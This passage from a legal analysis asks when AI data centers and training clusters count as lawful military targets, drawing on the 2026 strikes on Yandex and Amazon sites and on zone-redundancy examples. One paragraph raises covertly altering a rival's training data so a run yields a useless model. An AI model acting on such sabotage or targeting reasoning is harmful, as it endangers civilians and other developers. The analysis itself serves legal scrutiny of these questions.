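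This evidence shows that the range of targets was wide, but only some of it bears on how close a contribution must be. A pickup truck carrying fighters is a military objective under every interpretation, and so is a bridge that carries their supplies, whoever else uses it. Hathaway and colleagues count both as dual-use. Only the strikes on oil and banks test the limits of "effective contribution". The data also cover a single campaign, so the claim that practice has widened over decades depends on the historical account, not the count.

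The oil strikes show how civilians can be harmed when earning income for the enemy counts as contributing to military action. The coalition accepted that it had harmed civilians in eleven incidents involving oil targets, and most of the dead were truck drivers and refinery workers. It fired warning shots, or tried to, in eight of the eleven. According to local reports, an airstrike near Bayji in May 2015 killed six brothers who were distributing oil to other families. The coalition later conceded that its forces might have mistaken this for ISIS's oil trade, which looks much the same from the air.

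Hathaway and Revkin, who are law professors, propose the remedies. Khan took no part in them because of her role as a journalist. They ask states and the ICRC to declare that industries contributing only indirectly to military activities are not military objectives. Their list of protected objects includes banks that civilians and militants both use, businesses critical to the local economy, and the oil industry, "except fuel stored and used specifically for military purposes". Read literally, this wording would protect a refinery that sells diesel to both the army and ordinary drivers. Gill and colleagues would allow an attack on such a refinery, and Hathaway and Revkin also treat the fuel supply for military vehicles as an accepted target. The wording therefore needs to change if the aim is only to rule out attacks on revenue.

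Their other proposals apply once an object has qualified as a military objective. Attackers should gather better information about how civilians depend on it and, when judging proportionality, count the loss of its civilian uses and the foreseeable knock-on effects.

Published defenses of the American position mostly answer critics other than Hathaway and colleagues. Goodman's article dates from 2016, and *Why Striking Certain War-Sustaining Targets Can Save Lives*, a post on Duke University's Lawfire blog, directs readers to a rejoinder to Iulia Padeanu. The obvious reply to Hathaway and colleagues' Yale article would be Goodman's argument that the requirement of a definite advantage already sets a limit. They anticipate this reply, saying that whatever the requirement achieves in theory, American strikes on oil, banks and factories left whole communities struggling to survive. That is a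 strong reason to change the practice but a weaker argument about the definition, since an attack on an undoubted military objective can also ruin a community.

### A ladder of AI services

Suppose a commercial data center in a country at war runs a single AI service. The table below applies only the first part of the test to different services, starting with the one closest to the fighting. Klonowska and Schmitt have specifically discussed intelligence work and military AI applications in data centers. The other answers are based on rules that lawyers worked out for factories, fuel and oil wells.

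| AI service | Proximate nexus (study group) | Direct connection (Yale article, ICRC) | US manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live targeting support | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sorting intelligence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Writing weapons software | Yes | Yes, as arms production | Yes |
| Military logistics | Yes | Yes, if it supplies the fighting forces | Yes |
| Soldiers' payroll | Doubtful | No | Probably |
| Civilian research that may later help the army | No | No | No, while the benefit is speculative |
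| Export revenue or taxes from an AI company | No | No | Possibly, if the money demonstrably sustains the war |

A model that marks vehicles in drone video while an artillery battery waits to fire is part of the attack. A model that sorts intercepted calls is slightly further from the attack, because an officer still has to read the results and decide what to do. But gathering intelligence is itself a military activity, and Klonowska and Schmitt describe the threshold for an effective contribution as relatively low.

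Writing weapons software is one step further removed from military action. If a missile manufacturer uses a model to write guidance code, the servers running the model do part of the work of an arms factory, and the code ends up in the weapon. If the manufacturer uses a model only to draft job advertisements, the servers have about as much to do with the missiles as its stationery supplier does.

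There is also agreement on logistics. A model that decides which brigade receives shells and fuel helps that brigade fight, and Just Security's primer counts logistics as part of military action. Ukraine used similar reasoning to defend its July 2026 strikes on Wildberries warehouses in Russia, which it described as a supply route for drone parts. Those who require a direct connection would look at what the army is moving. They would easily accept a model that routes shells to the front, but probably not one that orders furniture for a training college.

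The readings give different results for payroll. Soldiers who go unpaid for long enough may desert, so payroll supports an army in some sense, and "the general prosecution of the war" is a broad enough phrase to include it. But few operations depend on whether wages arrive a few days late, so a proximate nexus is hard to show and a direct connection to war-fighting is even harder. Klonowska and Schmitt's example of park rangers does not settle the matter, because the rangers, unlike soldiers, are civilians with no military role. The attacker would have a better case if the enemy's troops were close to mutiny over missing pay, since another late payment could then take units out of the fighting within days.

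Civilian research fails the test because its contribution to military action does not exist yet. If a university uses a model to search for better battery materials that the army might want in five years, even a lawyer who accepts long causal chains would have trouble finding the "actual" contribution that the Harvard experts require. The research might pass the first part of the test under the US manual's loose wording on contribution, but the manual also rules out an advantage that is only hypothetical. If the army commissions the university to develop a battery for a particular attack drone, the work becomes weapons development and the answer changes.

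Taxes and export income are even further from the fighting than the battery research, but the American reading may cover them because they provide money now, while the battery has not yet been developed. Under that reading, an AI company that pays a lot of tax could in principle be more likely to count as a military objective than a laboratory whose discoveries might transform the next war.

### Whether economic importance makes compute a target

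An attacker could argue that AI matters so much to the enemy's economy that the enemy's large data centers are military objectives, whatever they compute. This argument fails on the majority reading of Article 52(2), which requires a contribution to military action. A contribution to the economy does not meet that requirement, however large it is.

The American reading does not support such a broad claim either. An attacker has to assess each object separately, as the primer's author stresses when discussing Russia's energy "sector" and Iran's transportation "network", so it cannot treat an "AI sector" as a single object. For any one data center, the attacker would have to show that it earns substantial income, that the government receives a share, and that this money sustains the war. If Goodman is right about the limits, the attacker would also have to show that the government could not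 easily replace the money. In a large economy with many taxpayers, the attacker will rarely be able to show all this.

A small state might sell computing to foreign customers as its neighbors sell oil, earn most of its public income from three large sites, and spend most of that income on a war. Under American doctrine, those sites could count as military objectives. The doctrine treats oil for export as a possible target because of the revenue it earns, and there is no obvious reason to treat exported computing differently. Most other states would regard the three sites as civilian until they began to serve the armed forces.

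The attacker might also cite the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, an arbitration body that in 2005 upheld an attack on a power station partly because it was economically important to Eritrea. The commission wrote that few military advantages are more evident than "effective pressure to end an armed conflict". The primer objects that this removes the word "military" from "military advantage", since bombing almost anything that people value puts pressure on their government. The commission's remarks on economic loss also concerned losses from "attacks against military objectives", so they presuppose a target that already qualifies and cannot show that economic importance makes it qualify.

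A government that adopts the economic argument, that income is enough to make a site a target, must also accept it from its enemies. The United States has more to lose from this than most countries because Amazon, Microsoft and Google are based there. Under this argument, Iran would not have to show that any site on Tasnim's March 2026 list did military work.

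## Training clusters and the strikes on Yandex's supercomputers

In October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine. Two of the sites held supercomputers that Yandex used to train AI models. Training is harder to classify than live targeting support or payroll, because it may end before any soldier uses the model.

### The October strikes

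The first drones reached Sasovo, a town southeast of Moscow, on the night of October 7–8. *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026), an early report by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes a fire that injured nobody but completely halted the data center, which housed the Chervonenkis and Lyapunov supercomputers. The following night, drones disabled part of Yandex's largest data center, in the Kaluga region southwest of Moscow. A third attack, on the night of October 10–11, shut down the data center in Vladimir, east of Moscow, which housed the Galushkin supercomputer. According to *Drone strike knocks Yandex data center offline* (2026), by the Ukrainian outlet NV, power failures in one availability zone of Yandex's cloud affected more than 80 cloud services and components, as well as the connection through which customers' software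 reaches YandexGPT, the company's language model.

In the following days, drones hit a data center belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which also develops AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the site as still under construction, while DIESL's *Data centre warfare* (2026), by a research group led from Aalto University in Finland, calls it a facility that Sberbank used. By October 23, Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) also listed a server farm belonging to the social network VKontakte among the sites hit.

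Yandex used its three supercomputers to train foundation language models, which are large general models that engineers can later adapt to particular tasks. One of the three, Chervonenkis, ranked 19th in the world in 2021 but has since dropped out of the top hundred, partly because sanctions made it hard to upgrade. All three use Nvidia A100 chips, an American design that Russia cannot easily replace, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out. None of the three was in Kaluga, so their use in training models cannot justify the strike there.

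Accounts of the damage to the supercomputers conflict. Four specialists told the science outlet T-invariant that they were convinced Yandex's computing equipment had been badly damaged. According to Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026), they reasoned that the cooling system, which draws in outside air and blows it past the servers, could have pulled in soot during a fire. Soot conducts electricity, so particles that settle between the closely spaced contacts on a circuit board can cause short circuits.

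On October 26, Yandex gave the opposite account, saying that all three supercomputers were unharmed, that it had moved them to safer places and that they would go on training language models (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026). Yandex could inspect the machines, while the specialists were reasoning from the design of the buildings, but the company also had customers and shareholders to reassure. It conceded that the machines were still offline, so the strikes at least interrupted the work of three clusters for more than two weeks.

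The strikes considerably damaged the sites, even if every supercomputer survived. The facilities hit in October made up about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity, and full repairs could take six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

### The machine-tool plant and the search for a military use

On the morning after the strike in Sasovo, Meduza could not yet tell whether Ukraine had meant to hit Yandex's data center or the Sasta machine-tool plant, and Ukraine had not commented. The data center has occupied part of Sasta's former premises since 2014. Sasta, which is on the sanctions lists of several Western countries, makes pipe-threading machines and, according to the Telegram news channel Astra, also provides a production base for defense companies.

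If Ukraine was aiming at the plant, it needed evidence that Sasta was doing work for arms production at the time. The damage to the data center would then have been incidental harm, which Ukraine had to weigh under the rule of proportionality. If Ukraine was aiming at the data center, the plant's defense work is irrelevant, because being next to an arms factory does not make Yandex's servers part of it.

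Later events suggest that the data center was the intended target. That evening President Volodymyr Zelensky said "We always respond in kind" and referred to Russia's attacks on Ukrainian data centers (Hyatt 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*, Kyiv Independent). On October 9, he described a strike on another Russian data center as a "symmetrical response". Strikes on three Yandex sites in four nights would also be an odd pattern for a campaign against machine tools. This evidence does not prove what the drone operators' orders were on the first night, and Ukraine had not officially confirmed the Vladimir strike when NV reported it.

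Public evidence does not establish whether the Russian armed forces used Yandex's computers. DIESL found that about 5 percent of the Russian public-sector internet domains in its sample appeared to depend directly on Yandex for email or content delivery. It concluded that the state probably kept most of its critical systems elsewhere, though it could not determine where. But internet records of this kind would not show whether an army unit rented Yandex's chips or a drone manufacturer trained a model on them.

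*Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov 2026) reports that Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, responded to the strikes with plans to protect other Yandex sites with the Defense Ministry's help. This suggests that the military has an interest in keeping the sites running, but it doesn't show that military work is done inside them. The protection could also create a new problem. An air-defense gun is a military objective, and if the army mounts one on a data center's roof, it is using the building for a military task regardless of what the servers are doing.

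Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced the activity of bots, automated accounts on social media. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others soon disputed this. Even if he was right, running bots is not necessarily military action. Accounts that praise the war or stir up foreign voters are propaganda, which most lawyers would not accept as a sufficient reason to bomb a building. The case for treating bots as military action would be stronger if they sent false orders to an enemy's troops.

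### Retaliation and the law on reprisals

Ukraine said the strikes were retaliation. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) also describes them as part of a wider effort to damage the Russian economy by hitting infrastructure that large companies depend on. Ukraine had given a military reason for its July strikes on the Wildberries warehouses, but Zelensky gave no comparable reason in his reported remarks on Yandex.

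Under Article 52(2) of the Protocol, an object qualifies as a military objective because of what it contributes to the enemy's military action. Retaliation is not a ground for attacking it, since an earlier attack by that enemy does not change what a Yandex server contributes. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other from its duties toward civilians.

A state may still want to claim that its attack was a reprisal, which in IHL is a normally unlawful act committed to make an enemy stop its own violations. Article 52(1) prohibits reprisals against civilian objects, which must not be the object "of attack or of reprisals". When the United Kingdom joined the Protocol, it reserved a right to respond in kind to serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, after a formal warning. Russia and Ukraine made no such reservation.

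The claim also requires that Russia violated IHL first. Russia's Defense Ministry said the Ukrainian data centers handled intelligence for Ukraine's forces. If that was true and Russia's strikes were otherwise lawful, Ukraine had no violation to answer with a reprisal. If it was false, Russia had attacked civilian objects, and Ukraine would then have to explain why Yandex's data centers were different from its own, although "in kind" suggests that they were the same.

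States that are not party to the Protocol, such as the United States and Iran, may have slightly more freedom to carry out reprisals. The ICRC's study of customary law does not find a settled ban on all reprisals against civilian objects in enemy territory, and the United States has objected to the Protocol's ban. But the study sets out strict conditions for any reprisal that remains lawful. The enemy must have committed a serious violation, and the aim must be to make it comply, not to punish it. The state must have no other effective way to do this, keep its response proportionate to the violation, take the decision at the highest level of government, and stop once the enemy complies. A symmetrical response might be proportionate and still fail the other conditions.

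A retaliatory motive does not make an attack unlawful either. If Ukrainian intelligence had good evidence that the Vladimir cluster was training a targeting model for the Russian army, Ukraine could lawfully have attacked it, subject to proportionality and precautions, even if Zelensky chose the date in retaliation for a Russian strike. The evidence would have to concern the Vladimir cluster itself. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* stresses, in its account of Schmitt's primer, that a finding about one facility does not decide the status of another.

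### Why training differs from arms production

The obvious comparison for a training cluster is an arms factory. Soldiers fire the factory's shells weeks later and hundreds of miles away, yet lawyers accept that the factory contributes to military action. A training cluster could therefore contribute too, even if its model becomes useful only later or runs in another city.

A training cluster differs from a shell factory because its product is not used up. An army that fires its shells needs more, so destroying the factory will leave it short. But the army can keep running a finished model without the cluster that trained it, so bombing the cluster does not take the model away once the weights have been copied elsewhere.

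The product of a training run is also harder to recognize as military than a shell on a production line, which has only one plausible use. A language model halfway through training is a set of numbers that may turn out to be good at translating manuals, writing code or planning ambushes, and engineers often discover what it can do by testing it after training. Some runs fail or produce a model no better than the last one.

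Klonowska and Schmitt addressed training in their March 2026 Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes, seven months before the attacks on Yandex. They accept that a data center can qualify as a military objective because it trains or updates military AI. However, they do not think a center qualifies merely because it trained a model that was later deployed in the conflict. The center must be in current use or have a planned future use. In context, this has to mean military use, since a cluster that trains a chatbot for schools is also in current use.

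They derive this limit from the requirement of a definite military advantage, because destroying a cluster that has finished its military work gains the attacker nothing. The first part of the test leads to the same result. Article 52(2) requires that objects "make" an effective contribution, in the present tense, and the purpose criterion extends this only to how the enemy intends to use the object in the future. A shipyard that built a destroyer ten years ago and now builds ferries is not a military objective, even if the destroyer is still in service.

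A cluster's past training runs are weak evidence on their own that it will train the next model an army uses. The Pentagon formally rejected Anthropic as a supplier while its forces were still using Claude, so even heavy use of one model does not show that an army will take the next. Still, AI companies rarely train just one model, and an attacker could reasonably argue that a cluster that produced the army's preferred model may well produce its successor, and that waiting for proof would let the enemy keep its lead. Nothing in Klonowska and Schmitt's position prevents an attacker from treating past runs as evidence of future ones.

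### Four training runs

Suppose a company in a country at war trained a chatbot on its cluster last year. The army has since copied the chatbot onto its own servers to sort intelligence, and the company now uses the cluster to forecast crop yields. The army's servers are now a military objective but the cluster is not, and this would be true even if the chatbot became the army's most valuable tool. This is the clearest application of Klonowska and Schmitt's rule.

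The answer is different if engineers are now fine-tuning the chatbot for drones, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as aerial images with every armored vehicle marked. The cluster is then being used to develop weapons, and the attacker need not wait for the first drone with the tuned model to fly. The case for treating the cluster as a military objective depends on how close the work is to a weapon. If a drone manufacturer has ordered the model for aircraft already in production, the contribution to military action is real and easy to identify. The contribution may be only "hypothetical or speculative", which the Harvard manual excludes, if two researchers are testing whether a language model can read aerial images at all.

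Tuning a model often needs only a fraction of a large cluster and may take only days. The work could finish before an attacker who knows about it strikes, and the cluster would then be civilian again unless the army had booked another run. Intelligence about a cluster goes out of date faster than intelligence about a factory, because factories take much longer to change what they make.

The attacker's case for striking a training cluster is strongest when the cluster regularly retrains a system already in the field. An army might retrain its drone software every two weeks because the enemy keeps changing its camouflage and decoys. Without new training, the drones would make more mistakes each month. The army then depends on the cluster much as artillery depends on a shell factory, which removes the main difference between the cluster and the factory. In Schmitt's airport exercise, buildings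 in regular military use stayed military objectives between uses. By the same reasoning, the cluster would remain a military objective between training runs. It would lose that status if the army froze the software or moved the retraining elsewhere for good.

The hardest training run to classify is one for a general-purpose model that the army may adopt. If a company is training a large language model to sell to banks, hospitals and anyone else, and generals have praised the previous version but ordered nothing, the cluster has no present military use. The attacker must therefore rely on its purpose, and the generals' praise falls well short of the near certainty that Klonowska and Schmitt require. It also falls short of the "high likelihood" in Schmitt's workshop report. Only the American phrase "intended or possible" use seems to cover the cluster, and the US manual still requires the expected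 advantage to be more than speculative.

If the army signs a contract to receive the model when training ends, the training run serves both military and civilian customers, like a factory that sells the same truck to the army and to farmers. Lawyers who would accept the truck factory as a target should accept the cluster too, provided the army wants the model for military work rather than administrative tasks such as answering pension questions. They might still hesitate because a truck can carry soldiers as soon as it leaves the factory, while an army usually has to test a new model and connect it to its systems before using it.

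On the public evidence, Yandex's supercomputers should be classified with the general model. The company trained language models on them and plans to do so again, and no known order from the Russian army connects a particular training run to military work. The Moscow Times reports that the Kremlin wants AI to ease a labor shortage that the war has worsened, and an attacker could argue that more automation might free more men to fight. But the same argument applies to other labor-saving machines, such as tractors and washing machines, and the army would benefit only if employers cut jobs and the men who lost them enlisted. At most, this argument would make the supercomputers war-sustaining objects, which most states do not regard as military objectives.

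### Clusters under construction

An unfinished data center does not yet contribute to military action, so an attacker must usually rely on its purpose. This is acceptable in principle, since nobody would expect an army to wait for the enemy to finish a new airbase before attacking it. The case for an attack depends on whom the building is for. An order from the defense ministry, or plans that include a secure link to a command network, would be good evidence of a military purpose.

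If the Sberbank site was still under construction, the starting assumption must be that Sberbank was building it for its own business, which needs computing for payments, accounts and its AI assistant. The Russian state owns a majority of Sberbank's shares, but state ownership does not show a military purpose any more than it does for a public hospital. To treat the site as a military objective, Ukraine would have needed information that the armed forces or an arms manufacturer were going to use it.

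An attack is harder to justify when the site has not yet opened. The US manual does not require the advantage of an attack to be immediate, so it does not rule out attacking a site that will open next year. But a customer can cancel, the chips may not arrive, and the war may end before the site opens. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which Klonowska and Schmitt quote, excludes attacks that offer only "potential or indeterminate advantages". A site that will open in a month with the army as its only tenant could pass this test, but an empty hall with no tenants could not.

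Attacking a data center before it opens may harm fewer civilians. An unfinished center has no customers to cut off and may be empty at night, whereas hospitals and banks may depend on it once it opens. The smaller harm does not by itself make the attack lawful, because proportionality limits attacks on military objectives and cannot make a civilian building a military objective. However, an attacker who is confident that the army will move in can count the smaller harm as a reason to strike early.

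Iran has explicitly threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus that its backers first envisioned covering ten square miles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The project's size and American partners would not make it a lawful target. Iran would have to know which part of the campus an enemy's armed forces were going to use, and even the developers of a project this large may not have decided that.

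### Disabling a rival's frontier project

The argument from purpose reaches furthest when the expected gain is superiority over every rival rather than a single weapon. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states will not let a rival gain sole control of an AI far more capable than people. They describe a standoff called "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which any state that seems about to pull ahead can expect others to sabotage its project, by methods ranging from covert cyberattacks to possible physical strikes on data centers. The paper is about strategy, mainly how such threats could deter a reckless race.

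A strike of this kind might well come in peacetime, so the attacker would first have to justify using force under the UN Charter. In 1981, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it had started operating, arguing that Iraq would use it to make weapons. The Security Council condemned the attack as a violation of the Charter. Bombing a rival's data center would also start an armed conflict, so IHL would apply from the first bomb, and the attacker could lawfully strike the cluster only if it were a military objective.

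Supporters could argue that a training cluster has a military purpose because of the strategic power a state expects from the model. They could compare the cluster to a plant that enriches uranium for a bomb. Few lawyers would call that plant civilian, even though no bomb exists yet and the government may hope never to use one. If a single model could design new weapons, break into command networks and plan a whole campaign, it might matter more than any bomb, and its government would be very unlikely to leave it to the private sector.

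The comparison works if the government has already decided to use the model for those tasks. A project that a defense ministry runs to produce cyberweapons has a military purpose before training ends. The comparison does not work for a company that is building the most capable model it can and hopes to sell it to everyone. "Strategic power" includes economic growth, scientific prestige and diplomatic influence as well as military strength, while Article 52(2) covers only military action. Treating the company's cluster as a target because the model could do so much would interpret "purpose" to mean capability, and the most useful civilian machines would be the first to lose protection.

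A possible advantage is not definite just because it is large. Supporters might reply that the stakes make up for the uncertainty, because it is very important to prevent even a small chance of permanent defeat. Klonowska and Schmitt do include the value of the desired effect among the factors that determine how much doubt an attacker may accept, but they are discussing doubt about whether an object is a military objective. Better intelligence can often reduce that doubt, but it cannot reveal a decision the rival government has not made, and nobody may know what the model can do until training ends.

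Yandex would be a poor candidate for such a strike even if the argument were sound. A Kremlin-aligned university cited by the Council on Foreign Relations estimates that Russia lags the United States and China in AI by as much as three to five years. The October strikes will barely affect the global AI race. The argument best fits clusters in the United States and China, where an attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

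Attacks are lawful only against military objectives, but covert sabotage may not count as an attack. A government could secretly alter a rival's training data so that the run produced a useless model, without damaging any chips. Under Germany's interpretation of the law, the harm to the information could make this an attack. Switzerland has left open whether an operation that causes no injury or physical damage can be one.

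## Definite military advantage when computing work can move elsewhere

Under the second part of the Article 52(2) test, destroying, capturing or neutralizing an object must offer the attacker a definite military advantage. Destroying a bridge forces an army to find another crossing, perhaps many miles away. But if a server is destroyed, its software may restart in another building. The attacker may then gain nothing, even if the server was doing military work when the bomb fell.

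### What makes an advantage definite and military

"Definite" concerns certainty. The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol excludes attacks that offer only potential or indeterminate advantages, and it requires those who order or carry out an attack to have enough information to judge this. Under the US manual, the advantage must be concrete and perceptible, but it need not be immediate. The two standards usually give the same result. An attacker who has no idea what runs in a data center can only hope for an advantage, which is not enough under either standard. If the attacker knows that the center runs the planning software for next week's offensive, the attack can meet both standards, even though the benefit will come days later.

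Neither standard sets a minimum size for the advantage. A gain of any size can be certain or speculative, so the word "definite" does not settle whether a very small gain is enough.

The advantage must also exist "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The US manual requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information they have at that moment. *DoD’s law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a post on a Duke University blog, contrasts this standard with speculation. An attacker who could not have known about a secret backup site therefore does not break the rule just because the backup made the strike pointless. But if the attacker does know about a backup, it is one of the circumstances in which the advantage must exist.

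The advantage must be military, which in Klonowska and Schmitt's Just Security analysis of the Gulf strikes means that it hinders the enemy's operations or improves the attacker's own. Destroying a data center can also bring non-military gains. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, suggests three plausible reasons for Iran's strikes on Amazon: to scare investors away from the Gulf, to affect or learn about its enemies' military systems, or to disrupt daily life so that ordinary people felt the war. Only the effect on military systems could count under Article 52(2).

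RUSI also mentions that such strikes use up the Gulf states' air defense missiles. That is a military gain, but Iran would get the same gain by sending drones at anything the defenders choose to protect, including a barracks. Under Article 52(2), the advantage must come from the object's destruction, and the defenders have already fired their missiles by the time a drone reaches the building.

Economic effects would be an unreliable basis for targeting even if the law allowed attackers to count them. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that Amazon's share price rose about 3 percent after the attack. Analysts expected frightened customers to pay for backup in more regions.

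### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had one region in the United Arab Emirates, with three availability zones, and another in Bahrain. In its public outage log, AWS (2026) reported that objects struck a data center in one of the UAE zones around 4:30 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, starting a fire. The fire department then shut off the building's power and its generators. According to RUSI and an analysis from Georgia Tech (2026), the drones came before dawn, but 4:30 a.m. Pacific time is 4:30 p.m. in Dubai. Their accounts may have come from reading Pacific time as local time.

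A second UAE zone lost power about 17 hours later, on the morning of March 2 in Dubai, and a zone in Bahrain failed at almost the same time. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed that drones "directly struck" two UAE facilities and that a nearby strike damaged the Bahrain site. Abuwasel lists outages at three large UAE banks, two payment companies and the ride-hailing platform Careem. Some of the affected businesses had no real presence in the Middle East and had not known that their work passed through it.

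More strikes on data centers followed, not all of them by Iran. On March 5, US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran, according to *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris. On March 11, a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a Tehran data center belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. Drone activity later disrupted Amazon's Bahrain region again, w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* (2026) reported on March 24. Georgia Tech's analysis cites a newspaper report that another drone hit an Amazon site in Bahrain on April 1, and an Iranian claim to have attacked an Oracle data center in Dubai the next day. Iran also claimed to have targeted Microsoft facilities, but Microsoft denied any hits or outages.

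In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, and the whole region became unavailable. On September 15, AWS announced that it could not restore anything that customers had stored only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, described Amazon's Bahrain region as effectively offline by then.

Iran's stated reasons for striking the Amazon sites are hard to reconcile. State media called them legitimate targets because the US military used AI hosted on AWS, such as Claude, for intelligence analysis and war simulations. But the Fars news agency said that Iran had deliberately hit the Bahrain site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work (Kahn 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). An attacker who bombs a building to find out what it does cannot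 yet expect a definite advantage from destroying it. Klonowska and Schmitt similarly argue that an attacker has to establish an object's status before the attack.

The US military ran Claude on Amazon's cloud, but that does not establish that it did so in the Gulf, and AWS declined to comment on the Iranian claim. Klonowska and Schmitt think it unlikely that US forces would use servers outside American territory or bases for their most sensitive operations. If any armed forces did use the Gulf sites, they suspect it was to run AI close to the fighting, not to store data. They also do not rule out that other states' forces were customers. RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel used the sites, and concludes that Iran could have had little confidence that attacking them would weaken either country. Georgia Tech's analysis suggests that data centers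 may have been targets of convenience because they are large, fragile and undefended.

### Three legal assessments

Moffet and Travers judge the Iranian attacks most harshly, calling them likely war crimes. They found no indication that the sites had a present or future military use, so the sites failed the first part of the test. They add that even if US and Israeli forces had used the sites, an attack might still have been indiscriminate, because a drone cannot pick out the military servers in a shared building. That argument concerns a different rule and depends on whether the object under attack is the server or the building. They say little about military advantage, but accept that destroying a data center inside a secure military area would provide it.

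Klonowska and Schmitt argue that the strikes violated IHL if the sites had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one. But if US or other forces relied on the sites for operations in the region, they argue, attacking them "clearly" offered a definite advantage. They are more cautious about the facts than Moffet and Travers, and more permissive about the law. Both pairs would probably agree that the public evidence does not show the sites to be military objectives.

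UNIDIR also found no public evidence of military use, but it treats definite military advantage as the central question for digital infrastructure. It writes that the assessment "must be independent of the existence of redundancy measures", such as backups, but does not explain why. One possible reason is that attackers can rarely see backup arrangements, since cloud companies do not publish where their customers' work runs. Another is that an army could otherwise protect its server halls from attack just by renting a spare one.

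These reasons are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the treaty. If an attacker knows that the enemy's work will continue in the next building without interruption, that knowledge is part of "the circumstances ruling at the time". Gill and colleagues' study group reasoned this way about internet cables, whose traffic can take another path. Klonowska and Schmitt take a middle position, that a backup reduces the advantage but does not remove it.

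### A hypothetical region with three zones

How much a backup reduces the advantage depends on spare capacity and on who gets it. Suppose a cloud region has three zones, each with 100 units of AI computing capacity. The armed forces need 20 units and civilian customers need 220, so 60 of the 300 units are spare. Any work can run in any zone. When capacity runs short, the provider serves the armed forces first. If *C* units survive an attack, the armed forces get 20 or *C*, whichever is smaller, and civilians get the rest, up to the 220 they need.

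The armed forces get their full 20 units unless all three zones are lost. If one zone is lost, 200 units remain and civilians get 180, which is 40 fewer than they need. If two zones are lost, civilians get 80.

The table also shows three variations, each of which changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Zones lost | Military units lost | Civilian units lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | One | 0 | 40 (18%) |
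| Original example | Two | 0 | 140 (64%) |
| Original example | Three | 20 | 220 (100%) |
| Five military units can run only in the lost zone | One | 5 | 35 (16%) |
| The only copy of the military data is in the lost zone | One | 20 | 20 (9%) |
| No spare chips, because civilians need 280 units | One | 0 | 100 (36%) |

In the original example, an attack on a single zone harms only civilians, and the attacker cannot count their 40 lost units as a military advantage. This holds even if the attacker destroys the zone where the military work was running and is correct about the work's contribution. The provider moves the work elsewhere without interruption, and civilian customers give up the space for it.

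Now suppose that five of the military units process live drone video and reach the armed forces through a direct line to one zone. The other zones would return the results too late. Destroying that zone stops the video analysis, which may be a large military gain even though five units are a small part of the region's capacity. Destroying either of the other two zones still has no effect on the armed forces. The three buildings can therefore differ in legal status, even if they are identical, because only one has the direct line.

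Such cases are probably uncommon within a region, because its zones are close together. Delay matters more when the work has to leave the region. Klonowska and Schmitt call delay the main obstacle to using AI in highly time-sensitive operations. A drone operator in the Gulf might well notice if the computing moved to Europe, but an analyst who asks a language model to summarize a hundred intercepted calls would not, because the model takes far longer to write its answer than the answer takes to travel.

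Data that cannot be moved makes a greater difference. If the only copy of an intelligence archive is in one zone, destroying the zone ends all the work that depends on the archive, even if plenty of chips are free elsewhere. Civilians lose less than in the original example because the armed forces no longer need the 20 units. Some civilian customers in the Gulf suffered a similar loss because they had data only in places that AWS could not restore. An army that loses its archive might still have a copy of its model, since the weights are easy to duplicate, but it would have nothing for the model to analyze.

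Laws can also limit where data moves. Abuwasel notes that many governments require sensitive public data to stay within their borders, so an emergency transfer abroad may be illegal. In the example, this rule would not help an attacker who destroys one zone, because the data can still move to the other two. It would matter only if all three failed. Even then, a government can waive its own rule, and some governments prepare by storing data abroad. RUSI cites Estonia's "data embassy", which holds copies of state data in another country.

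A shortage of chips need not hurt the armed forces if the provider puts their work first. If civilians need 280 units of computing, the armed forces need 20, and the region has no spare capacity, losing a zone that supplies 100 units would leave civilians 100 short, while the armed forces would still get all 20. An attacker would benefit from the shortage only if the provider could not give military work priority. If the provider shared the shortage equally, everyone would lose a third of their computing, including about 7 of the 20 military units. The head of an Amazon partner company told Haranas that people do not realize how scarce capacity for AI inference is. He has an interest in more data centers, but if he is right, the effect of a strike on an army could depend on whether its contract gives it priority.

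### What the Gulf outages add to the example

In the example, an attack destroys only computing capacity. Amazon's outages show that a cloud can fail in other ways. At first, events followed the example. After the first UAE zone went down, AWS reported that customers who ran their software in several zones were unaffected. Its main storage service, which AWS had designed to survive the total loss of one zone, also kept working normally.

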